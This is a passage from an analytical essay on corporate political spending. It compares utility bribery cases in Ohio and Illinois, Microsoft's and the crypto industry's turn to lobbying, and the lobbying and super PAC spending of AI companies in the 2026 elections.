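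FirstEnergy's side had hired a media consultant to promote the bill. Householder's strategist told them to fire the consultant and give the money to Generation Now if they expected the Speaker's continued support. Juan Cespedes, a lobbyist for the nuclear subsidiary, testified that it "had no choice". The company then paid about $15 million in two months, five times as much as it had paid in the previous two years. The money FirstEnergy had already spent on Householder's career was valuable only if he stayed friendly, so he could now demand more, just as an official can demand more from the owner of a power plant once it is built.

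House Bill 6, which promised a $1.3 billion rescue, became law in July 2019. Opponents had 90 days to collect about 265,000 signatures for a referendum. Householder assured FirstEnergy that he would do everything in his power to stop them, and the company sent Generation Now another $38 million. Almost two-thirds of FirstEnergy's money therefore went to defending a law that had already passed. Householder's allies pressed the attorney general to reject the petition, hired operatives to discredit the people collecting signatures, and tried to buy inside information from the referendum campaign. The attorney general rejected the first petition and approved a revised one, which left opponents 54 days to collect signatures, and they fell short.

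A state court blocked the charge for the nuclear rescue before customers started paying it, and the legislature repealed it in 2021. FirstEnergy admitted to conspiring with public officials and agreed to pay $230 million, half of it to a programme that helps poorer Ohioans with their bills, according to *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme* reports a later $20 million settlement with the state. Together these penalties were about four times what the company had paid to Householder's groups.

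The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to a second official. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) identifies him as Sam Randazzo, whom the governor appointed as the state's chief utility regulator shortly after the payment. Randazzo died while facing charges. Ohio tried Dowling and the former chief executive, Chuck Jones, over the payment, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. One difficulty was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. A grand jury indicted both men again in June 2026.

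Householder is serving 20 years in prison. The US Supreme Court let his conviction stand in April 2026 (Wen 2026, writing for the Ohio Democratic Party). His supporters say that prosecutors singled him out. In WCPO's *Federal appeals court upholds conviction of Householder in public corruption case*, the attorney Scott Pullins says that other officials took undisclosed money from FirstEnergy and helped pass the bill. If he is right, even this investigation recorded only part of the exchange.

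### ComEd and the Speaker of the Illinois House

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which supplies electricity to Chicago, also began by wanting a law, one that would replace its regulator's judgement with a formula. In 2007 it asked the regulator for an extra $318 million a year and got $74 million. The regulator was still rejecting about $100 million of the company's annual costs in the years before 2011, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Madigan*, reproduced on FindLaw. To get the law passed, ComEd needed the support of Michael Madigan, a Democrat who was Speaker of the Illinois House for more than three decades.

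In August 2011 ComEd began paying $4,000 a month, through a lobbyist's firm, to a former alderman and ally of Madigan. A ComEd executive testified that the man did no work. In October ComEd guaranteed at least 850 hours of work a year to a law firm founded by one of Madigan's fundraisers. The next day Madigan and a large majority of legislators overrode the governor's veto of the formula law. By 2019 ComEd had paid more than $1.3 million to five of Madigan's associates and $1.8 million to the law firm. It projected a much larger gain, about $400 million in added shareholder value, from extending the formula from 2018 to 2022.

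Madigan's side could also apply pressure. His office proposed that the formula expire, and ComEd accepted this only after learning that the bill would not move otherwise. The company then had to return to the legislature repeatedly for extensions. A politician could use an expiry date to secure a steady income for his friends, but legislators also use expiry dates to check whether a law is working.

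In 2016 ComEd considered giving the law firm less work. Michael McClain, a ComEd lobbyist and friend of Madigan, warned the company's chief executive that this would "provoke a reaction from our Friend". She apologised, and the company renewed the contract. In 2019 another lobbyist predicted on tape that if ComEd stopped paying Madigan's associates, Madigan would no longer feel obliged to help the company. He added that Madigan "won't say it".

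The threat, then, was to stop granting favours. The court's account gives no sign that Madigan created ComEd's original problem, which came from a rate freeze and a strict regulator. In 2018 he passed on word of a bill to give poorer customers a lower rate. ComEd opposed it because other customers would have had to pay more. McClain took the message as permission to kill the bill, and it did not pass. This favour was defensive, but nothing suggests that anyone introduced the bill to raise money.

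ComEd agreed in 2020 to pay $200 million and admitted arranging the jobs and contracts to influence and reward Madigan, according to *Commonwealth Edison Agrees to Pay $200 Million to Resolve Federal Criminal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois. The company apologised in Exelon's *ComEd Reaches Agreement to Resolve Justice Department Investigation* and blamed a small number of senior employees and contractors. A later Illinois law replaced the formula with a different way of setting rates.

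In 2025 a jury convicted Madigan on 10 of 23 counts, acquitted him on seven and deadlocked on the other six. Some of the convictions concerned a separate scheme in which he offered to recommend an alderman for a state board in exchange for business for his law firm and his son. He received seven and a half years in prison and a $2.5 million fine. His lawyers argued that the evidence did not amount to a crime. The Supreme Court declined on December 7, 2026, to hear his appeal, and his release date is October 2031 (Miller, 2026, *US Supreme Court declines to take up Madigan's appeal*).

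ComEd recorded its payments to Madigan's friends as lobbying and legal fees, so none of them would have looked like political money in public records. FirstEnergy hid its payments in non-profits. In a statement quoted by Power Magazine, it called these non-profits "central" to its effort to influence legislation. The statistical studies of lobbying reports and PAC contributions could not have detected the most important payments in either case.

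### Why one payment can be both bribery and extortion

The payments to Householder counted as both bribery and extortion in the same trial. American federal law treats the two as overlapping, although economists consider them nearly opposite transactions.

The main federal law on extortion, the Hobbs Act, covers two ways of getting someone's property with his consent. One is the wrongful use of force or fear, as when a gangster sells protection. The other is "under color of official right", which originally suggested an official who falsely claimed his office entitled him to a fee. The Supreme Court gave that phrase a broader meaning in Evans v. United States (1992). Evans, a county commissioner in Georgia, had taken $8,000 from an undercover agent posing as a property developer who wanted land rezoned. The Court held that an official commits extortion if he takes a payment he isn't due,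 knowing it is in return for official acts. He does not have to threaten anyone or even ask for the money.

The federal bribery statute used against Madigan applies to an official who corruptly "solicits or demands" something of value and equally to one who merely accepts it. Who asked first therefore makes little difference to an official's guilt, though it matters a great deal to economists. It can also matter to the person who paid, because the law punishes both sides of a bribe, whereas the payer in an extortion case is in principle the victim. Prosecutors charged FirstEnergy with conspiring with public officials, even though they also charged Householder with a conspiracy that included extorting the company.

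Both offences require a quid pro quo, in which the official takes money in exchange for a promise of specific official action. The Sixth Circuit held that the two sides must understand the bargain but need not state it, and that jurors can infer it from what people said and did. Otherwise officials could avoid the law by leaving the bargain unspoken. The quid pro quo requirement protects ordinary campaign donors, who often hope that a candidate will help them. Householder asked the Supreme Court whether a candidate's knowledge of what the donor believed was enough to meet this requirement, and the Court declined to hear the case.

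Some judges think Evans was a mistake. Amul Thapar, one of the three judges who upheld Householder's conviction, suggested that the Supreme Court should overturn Evans (The Plain Dealer, 2025).

In 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed bribery law by holding that the statute used in the Illinois cases does not cover a gratuity, a reward for an official act that the official had not agreed to sell. That decision undid the bribery convictions of Anne Pramaggiore, ComEd's former chief executive, according to her law firm, Sidley (2026). An appeals court overturned her remaining convictions and McClain's in 2026. Prosecutors may retry them, and the judges said they were "not suggesting that Pramaggiore and McClain are innocent" (WNIJ, 2026). Madigan's convictions survived because his jury had to find an exchange rather than a gratuity.

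Under these rules, an extortion conviction doesn't prove that an official threatened a loss, so researchers cannot measure rent extraction by counting convictions. Such a count would also miss extraction for the government's own benefit. In Wilkie v. Robbins (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Hobbs Act does not apply when officials demand property for the government rather than for themselves. The Act therefore does not cover a president who threatens a tariff to get lower prices for Medicaid.

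### Microsoft's turn to lobbying

Federal regulators started investigating Microsoft in 1990, and in 1994 the company agreed to restrictions on how it licensed its software. It did not hire its first in-house Washington lobbyist until 1995, and he initially worked from a sales office in the Maryland suburbs. Microsoft spent roughly $2 million on federal lobbying in 1997, which was little for one of the world's most valuable companies.

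In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems. By 2000 the company's annual lobbying spending had risen to more than $6 million, and Microsoft and its employees gave more than $4 million in the 2000 election cycle. Sidak had named Microsoft as the kind of successful innovator that officials would target, and the timing seems to support him.

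Nobody has produced evidence that prosecutors offered to drop the antitrust case against Microsoft for money, and they received none of the company's political spending. Microsoft's rivals had asked for the case. Netscape, whose web browser Microsoft was trying to displace, sent the Justice Department a long complaint in 1996, and several competitors later financed a group that lobbied for enforcement. Microsoft said that these companies wanted the government to win for them what they could not win from customers. The rivals did have a selfish interest, but their complaints had merit. In 2001 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the main finding that Microsoft had broken the law, though it rejected an order to split the company in two.

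Microsoft used some of its new influence against antitrust enforcers. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that the company's lobbyists were urging Congress to cut the budget request of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Microsoft thought the division was wasting public money. Whatever the motive, the lobbying was closer to the threats against officials that Dal Bó and colleagues describe than to a shakedown.

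The Bush administration settled the case against Microsoft in November 2001, its first year in office, without a break-up. Some critics suspected that politics had helped Microsoft, and nine of the states suing the company refused to join the settlement. But the appeals court had already made a break-up less likely, and the judge who reviewed the terms approved nearly all of them. If Microsoft was paying for protection, it got little for its money before the courts intervened. It was still spending around $10 million a year on lobbying in the early 2020s, a decade after court supervision ended. This is consistent with the idea that companies learn to lobby during an emergency and then keep their lobbyists.

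### Fairshake and the crypto industry

The crypto industry responded to a similar threat much faster and with much more money. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for operating without registration. SEC chair Gary Gensler argued that existing investor-protection laws already covered most crypto tokens. Coinbase replied that the SEC was punishing companies for breaking rules it had refused to write. A federal appeals court gave this view some support in January 2025, when it ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why it would not make new rules.

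Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz each gave more than $40 million to Fairshake, a super PAC. Fairshake and two affiliated committees, one for each party's candidates, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary, who had allied herself with the crypto industry's critics. In Ohio they spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for financial regulation. They also spent about $10 million each to support the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. Most of their advertisements did not mention crypto.

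Porter, Brown and most of Fairshake's other opponents lost, but the money may not have been decisive. Porter finished far behind the two leading candidates in her primary. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump won by 11. A legislator deciding how to vote on a crypto bill might still worry about the spending, because an incumbent would rather not have $40 million spent against them, even if it moves only a few thousand votes.

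Policy then changed quickly. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, saying it wanted to rebuild its approach to crypto and was not judging the merits of the claims. The GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value), passed the Senate with support from eighteen Democrats, and Trump signed it in July. The House also passed a broader bill on crypto markets that month.

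Fairshake may not have caused all of this. Trump had promised in July 2024 to dismiss Gensler, his family had its own crypto business, and a new president normally appoints a new SEC chair. Coinbase also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and Ripple gave nearly $5 million, and those donations may have had an influence too. The legislation is better evidence of Fairshake's effect because it needed votes from Democrats who had seen what happened to Brown. Some of them may still have supported it on the merits, since it required issuers to back their tokens with safe reserves.

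There is no evidence that Gensler or his allies in Congress wanted to be paid to back down. The crypto industry first defended itself against enforcement, then bought influence over the rules by helping friendly candidates and frightening others. The founders of AI super PACs have since copied this combination of reward and threat.

### How the cases fit the predictions

The table compares these cases on four of the six predictions that separate the two explanations. There is too little evidence to score the other two, on share prices and on attitudes to limits on giving. "Favour" means an observation is closer to what the favour-buying account predicts, and "protection" means it is closer to what the rent-extraction account predicts.

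| Case | Who moved first | Who received the money or benefit | Did rival firms act together? | Did the issue keep returning? | Best overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare clause, 2003 | The industry sought it (favour) | Candidates, and later a former chairman who took an industry job (either) | Yes, for an industry-wide gain (favour) | Yes, until opponents won in 2022 (either) | Favour |
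| Medicare negotiation, 2022 | Congress (either) | Medicare and patients (neither) | Yes, in opposing it (either) | Yes, but nobody offered to sell an exemption (neither) | A sincere rule |
| Drug agreements, 2025 | The administration (protection) | Patients, Medicaid and American factories, if companies kept their promises (either) | No, each bargained alone (protection) | The tariff reprieve lasts three years (protection) | Protection, with a public purpose |
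| House Bill 6 | FirstEnergy offered, then Householder demanded (both) | The official who could deliver or withdraw the favour (both) | Only one company stood to gain (favour) | Opponents sought a referendum (neither) | Favour, then protection |
| ComEd | The company sought a law, and Madigan's circle pressed for jobs (both) | Allies of the official who controlled the bills (both) | Only one company paid (either) | Yes, because the formula expired (protection) | Favour, kept up by pressure |
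| Microsoft | Prosecutors, after rivals complained (neither) | Lobbyists and politicians, but not the prosecutors (neither) | No, rivals were on the other side (favour, for the rivals) | No, the courts settled it (neither) | Defence against sincere enforcement |
| Fairshake | The SEC sued, then the industry organised (neither) | Campaigns for friendly candidates and against critics (favour) | Yes (either) | Congress passed one law quickly (favour) | Favour, with threats against officials |

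## What AI firms spend and what they ask for

In mid-2022 Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Four years later those three companies, together with Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, were paying 324, or about three for every five members of Congress. The count comes from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. AI investors and companies have also built super PACs modeled on the crypto industry's Fairshake. Anthropic has spent money to support stricter AI rules, while investors in its main rival, OpenAI, have backed lighter ones.

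### Federal lobbying

The table shows each company's federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most figures come from Issue One's reviews of disclosure reports, including Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* for 2024 and *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* for 2025. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) supplies the 2023 figures for Meta and OpenAI. The other 2023 figures, except Anthropic's, are calculated from later totals and growth rates.

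| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | at most 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's early lobbying spending is uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports $210,000 in 2023 and just over $5.1 million in total since then, which leaves at most $1.8 million for 2024. But Issue One dates the company's first lobbying to March 2024.

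Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 22 percent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That growth rate implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. If spending grew 22 percent from Issue One's total, the third-quarter figure was probably nearer $5.4 million.

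Google's totals show a similar gap, with $3.57 million in the second quarter by Axios's count and $5.3 million by Issue One's. The counts probably differ in which subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms they include. A company's own report should already cover what it pays outside firms, so adding those firms' reports can count the same money twice. In every count, the three large companies have long spent heavily and their totals have changed fairly slowly, while spending by the three newer companies has grown several-fold from almost nothing.

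The reports show much less about what the companies want. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI estimated its spending at $890,000 and named four lobbyists. Under "specific lobbying issues" it listed subjects such as copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure, but it named no bill and stated no position. It reported contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor Departments. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI was asking for a law or trying to stop one, or whether an official had contacted the company first.

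Two reviews of the 2026 reports, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), give a rough idea of each company's priorities:

- Anthropic lobbied on export controls, AI safety standards, cybersecurity, military procurement, energy infrastructure and permitting.
- OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure.
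- Nvidia lobbied on changes to export controls.
- Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and AI training for workers. Meta also listed AI transparency and energy infrastructure.
- Microsoft lobbied on AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents and copyright, among other things.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Bloomberg Government estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work across all clients in 2025. Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, was a dominant subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

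### Does lobbying follow threats?

If companies lobby mainly to protect themselves, their spending should rise when officials threaten them. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. That quarter it lobbied on "acceptable use policy" and supply chain risk, the subjects of the dispute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which led to its models going offline. Anthropic spent almost $2 million that quarter, a record.

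The export controls explain little of this increase, though, because they came in the last month of the quarter and Anthropic's spending had already passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025. The Pentagon dispute better explains the rise in early 2026. But OpenAI's lobbying also nearly doubled over the year to that quarter, and Anthropic was by then large enough to want an ordinary corporate lobbying operation. An official who threatens a company gains nothing directly from its lobbying fees, which go to lobbyists, so even a perfect match between threats and lobbying would show only that companies defend themselves.

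Nvidia's spending is easier to connect to one decision. Its lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025 while it sought permission to sell more advanced chips in China. Quarterly spending fell from $1.9 million in the third quarter to $1.4 million in the fourth, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and Trump approved sales of the H200 in December. The drop doesn't show whether the spending was offensive or defensive, because a company would cut back after either winning a favour or ending a threat. Nvidia's ballroom gift was five times its lobbying spending for the year, so lobbying reports alone leave out most of what it paid.

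### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest AI election network. It started in August 2025 with a planned budget of $100 million, soon after the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

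The network's leaders want one national framework. They say a patchwork of state rules would slow the use of AI, deprive American workers of its benefits and help China take the lead. The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It is also linked to a non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

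The super PAC Leading the Future reported $50.1 million in receipts for 2025 in its FEC filings, but it announced that it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for its affiliates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. The two men and their firm gave all of the $25 million that the super PAC received in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

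OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and one AI company, Perplexity, have given money too. Axios does not list OpenAI itself as a donor. The distinction between OpenAI and its president matters for working out who controls the money, but a legislator facing millions of dollars in advertising may not care which of them it came from.

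### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its non-profit, Public First Action. Three super PACs have ties to it: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. The network wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state laws without putting adequate rules in their place.

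Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow the money to be spent on election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to Public First PAC, which can spend it on elections.

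Anthropic's condition restricts how its own gift is spent but has less effect on Public First Action's total election spending. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on policy advertising and half on elections. A $20 million gift restricted to policy advertising lets it put all of its other money into elections and still spend twice as much on policy advertising as it had planned. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, so other donors could easily have supplied that money without breaking Anthropic's condition. Outsiders can't check this because the group doesn't publish those donors' names.

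Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the network's Public First PAC in the second quarter. Some OpenAI employees were therefore paying to oppose another network that their company's president was funding.

### Meta's committees

Meta funds its political spending with company money. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which opposes state AI bills that Meta considers burdensome. It committed another $65 million to two committees, Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Meta also has its own committee for California and funds another with Google that focuses on the state's legislature. The company argues that inconsistent state rules threaten American innovation.

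Meta would benefit from a single federal law that overrode state laws, but its political money is going mainly to state lawmakers. That is a sensible precaution for a company that doubts Congress will act soon. State races also cost less than Senate races, so $110 million could influence far more of them.

### What voters cannot see

Each of the two main networks keeps a different part of its finances private. Public First Action hides most of its donors. In a May 2026 complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, accused Leading the Future's affiliates of hiding whom they paid. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the complaint's allegation that American Mission and Think Big sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with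 no public presence. The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law.

The names of a super PAC's suppliers matter because a consultant who also works for the candidate could pass along information that lets the two coordinate, which the law prohibits. Paying the consultant through a Delaware company would make this harder to detect. The complaint does not prove that any such coordination happened, and there are innocent reasons to pay through an intermediary, such as having one firm book all the advertising.

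### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks' biggest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers central Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent slightly less. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, also funded a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

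It is unclear whether Leading the Future's spending achieved its aim. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose a supporter of light regulation. The early advertisements seem to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, and he might have done worse if neither network had spent money on the race.

Tullock's contest model gives a rough estimate of how much the seat would have to be worth to justify the spending. If two rivals value a prize at V₁ and V₂ and spend x₁ and x₂, for a total of X, the first should keep spending until V₁x₂/X² = 1, so V₁ = X²/x₂, and likewise V₂ = X²/x₁. If Public First spent $15 million and Leading the Future $8.1 million, the seat was worth about $66 million to Public First and $36 million to Leading the Future.

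One new House member is unlikely to be worth that much. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted by Michigan Public, thought the networks were sending a message to other candidates. Her explanation fits Leading the Future's response to the RAISE Act. New York Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties before it became law. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but still opposed Bores for having wanted a stronger one, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

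As with the threats against officials that Dal Bó and colleagues modelled, the amount spent on punishing Bores could understate its influence if other legislators quietly dropped similar bills. Public First's spending could encourage sponsors of strict bills by showing them that someone will defend them. No one has yet measured either effect.

### The November 2026 results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. These records are little evidence of what the money did, because a super PAC can achieve a high success rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

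The networks then became much more cautious. In an analysis of FEC records published shortly before the general election, Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Baldwin and colleagues found similar caution in corporate giving after school shootings.

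Spending on a candidate who is certain to win may earn the goodwill of someone who will soon vote on AI bills, or it may simply improve the super PAC's win record, but it cannot be meant to change the result. Leading the Future said it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

In the competitive race where it spent the most, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. Their party is a simpler explanation for those defeats than their views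 on AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he meant that it wasn't winning over voters, the results of the ballot measures support him. It could still have influenced legislators, who know that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $40 million to nearly $200 million, mainly because they measure different things. The largest in the table comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

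| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | Spending on congressional races by AI-focused super PACs up to mid-June 2026 | OpenSecrets, in Michigan Public |
| At least $44 million | Spending by the two main networks on 40 candidates up to the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks on primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle | Tech Influence Watch, in Stan |
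| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits, whether or not the groups have spent them | Campaign Legal Center |

The $79 million figure best measures what AI super PACs spent to influence congressional elections. It excludes state races, and so most of Meta's money, as well as policy advertising and cash the groups still hold. The $180 million figure better measures what the industry was willing to commit, but it counts personal gifts along with company money, and Anthropic's restricted donations along with money meant for campaigns.

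Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that technology leaders had put more than $190 million into their super PACs by April, and describes the spending as part of a campaign to "kill safeguards". The total seems to be the sum of the $140 million that Leading the Future said it had raised and the $50 million that Public First Action then held. If so, about a quarter of the money belonged to Public First Action, which wants more safeguards.

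### Offensive and defensive aims

The next table classifies the main things AI companies and their networks have asked for, measured against the law as it stood in 2026.

| Aim | Main supporters | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national rulebook | Leading the Future | Both | It would override state laws already in force (offensive) and head off state bills still pending (defensive) |
| Limits on liability | Meta | Offensive | It would end claims that people can already bring |
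| Power and land for data centres | The Data Center Coalition, Anthropic and Meta | Mostly offensive | Companies want permits and grid connections faster, though fighting a new local ban is defensive |
| Mandatory safety rules | Public First and Anthropic | Offensive | Developers would have new duties, though protecting existing state laws from preemption is defensive |
| Looser limits on chip exports | Nvidia | Offensive | Nvidia would gain sales that the rules prohibit |
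| Limits on military use of its models | Anthropic | Defensive | Anthropic is trying to keep restrictions it had already set |

The entry on liability is based on an allegation by Issue One that Meta tried to add language to a children's online safety bill that would have given technology companies complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Juries in California and New Mexico had recently found against Meta in cases about harm to children, so the company had a lot to gain from immunity. The provision concerned social media more than AI, but similar language could cover chatbots.

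Most of the aims are offensive, so AI companies want more than to be left alone. Offensive aims are not necessarily bad for the public. A national rulebook could be strict, and a data centre that gets its permit sooner might harm nobody.

The two networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both support some safeguards, including protection for children online. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes all state laws and cites its support for the final RAISE Act. Carson says preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". The networks mainly disagree about how demanding the federal rules must be before Congress overrides state laws.

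### Would the rules help the companies that pay for them?

Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to hold back its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". The logic is sound. Suppose a law requires safety testing that costs $50 million a year. A developer already spending $40 million on testing would have to add $10 million, while a rival spending $10 million would have to add $40 million. The law would give the first developer a $30 million advantage each year, which would exceed a $40 million donation within two years.

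Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will seek this kind of rule, but how well the theory fits depends on whom the rule covers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it can't do much to keep out start-ups. A law like that could still cost OpenAI, Google and Meta more than Anthropic if those three had been doing less testing. Anthropic would also lose the option of cutting its own testing if competition intensified.

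Leading the Future's donors have interests of their own. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. Light rules would reduce these companies' costs and remove the advantage that strict rules give to careful developers. But a start-up can't afford to comply with fifty different state laws as easily as Google can, so a single national law could increase competition. The network's argument against a patchwork of state laws therefore has merit.

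We can learn more from a network's spending when its interests and its stated reasons would lead it to spend differently. Leading the Future's spending against Bores suggests that it cares how strict the rules are, as well as how many there are. It spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress, where he would have worked on national law. If it objected only to a patchwork of state laws, it could accept a strict national law, which would be just as uniform as a lenient one.

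Public First hasn't faced an equally clear test, because its stated reason for wanting safety rules and Anthropic's commercial interest would both lead it to support them. A better test would be a rule that improved safety but cost Anthropic more than its competitors, such as a limit on the kind of model it sells most. If Public First supported such a rule, it would be hard to dismiss the network as a way to burden Anthropic's rivals.

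### How the spending fits the two explanations

Little of the election spending looks like donors paying legislators for protection from regulation. Leading the Future began after its backers had failed to get a moratorium, and Public First began in response to Leading the Future. In both cases private donors seem to have acted first. The donors faced a real threat of regulation because state legislators had already proposed many AI bills, but none of these accounts describes a legislator offering to drop a bill for money.

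The choice of recipients also suggests that the spending was not payment for protection. Officials who sell protection would be expected to collect from the companies they threaten, but Leading the Future spent money trying to defeat Bores, who had sponsored the kind of law it feared. Most of the rest of its money supported friendly candidates, which is consistent with donors either buying favours or helping people who agreed with them. Super PACs also cannot give to candidates directly, so they are poorly suited to paying off a hostile official.

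A shakedown of the whole industry should bring rival companies together, so the industry's divisions are also evidence against one. Anthropic has funded one side and OpenAI's investors the other. Anthropic has supported tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia wants looser ones. Companies cooperate more where their interests coincide, as in the Data Center Coalition. The climate bill divided energy companies in much the same way.

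Republicans in Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed. This gives some support to extraction, because each attempt gives both networks a reason to raise more money. Preemption meets two of McCaffery and Cohen's conditions for a lucrative issue, since rich groups are on opposite sides and a decision would last. By late 2026 it no longer met their third, voters' indifference, because voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so ordinary disagreement could explain the repeated failures.

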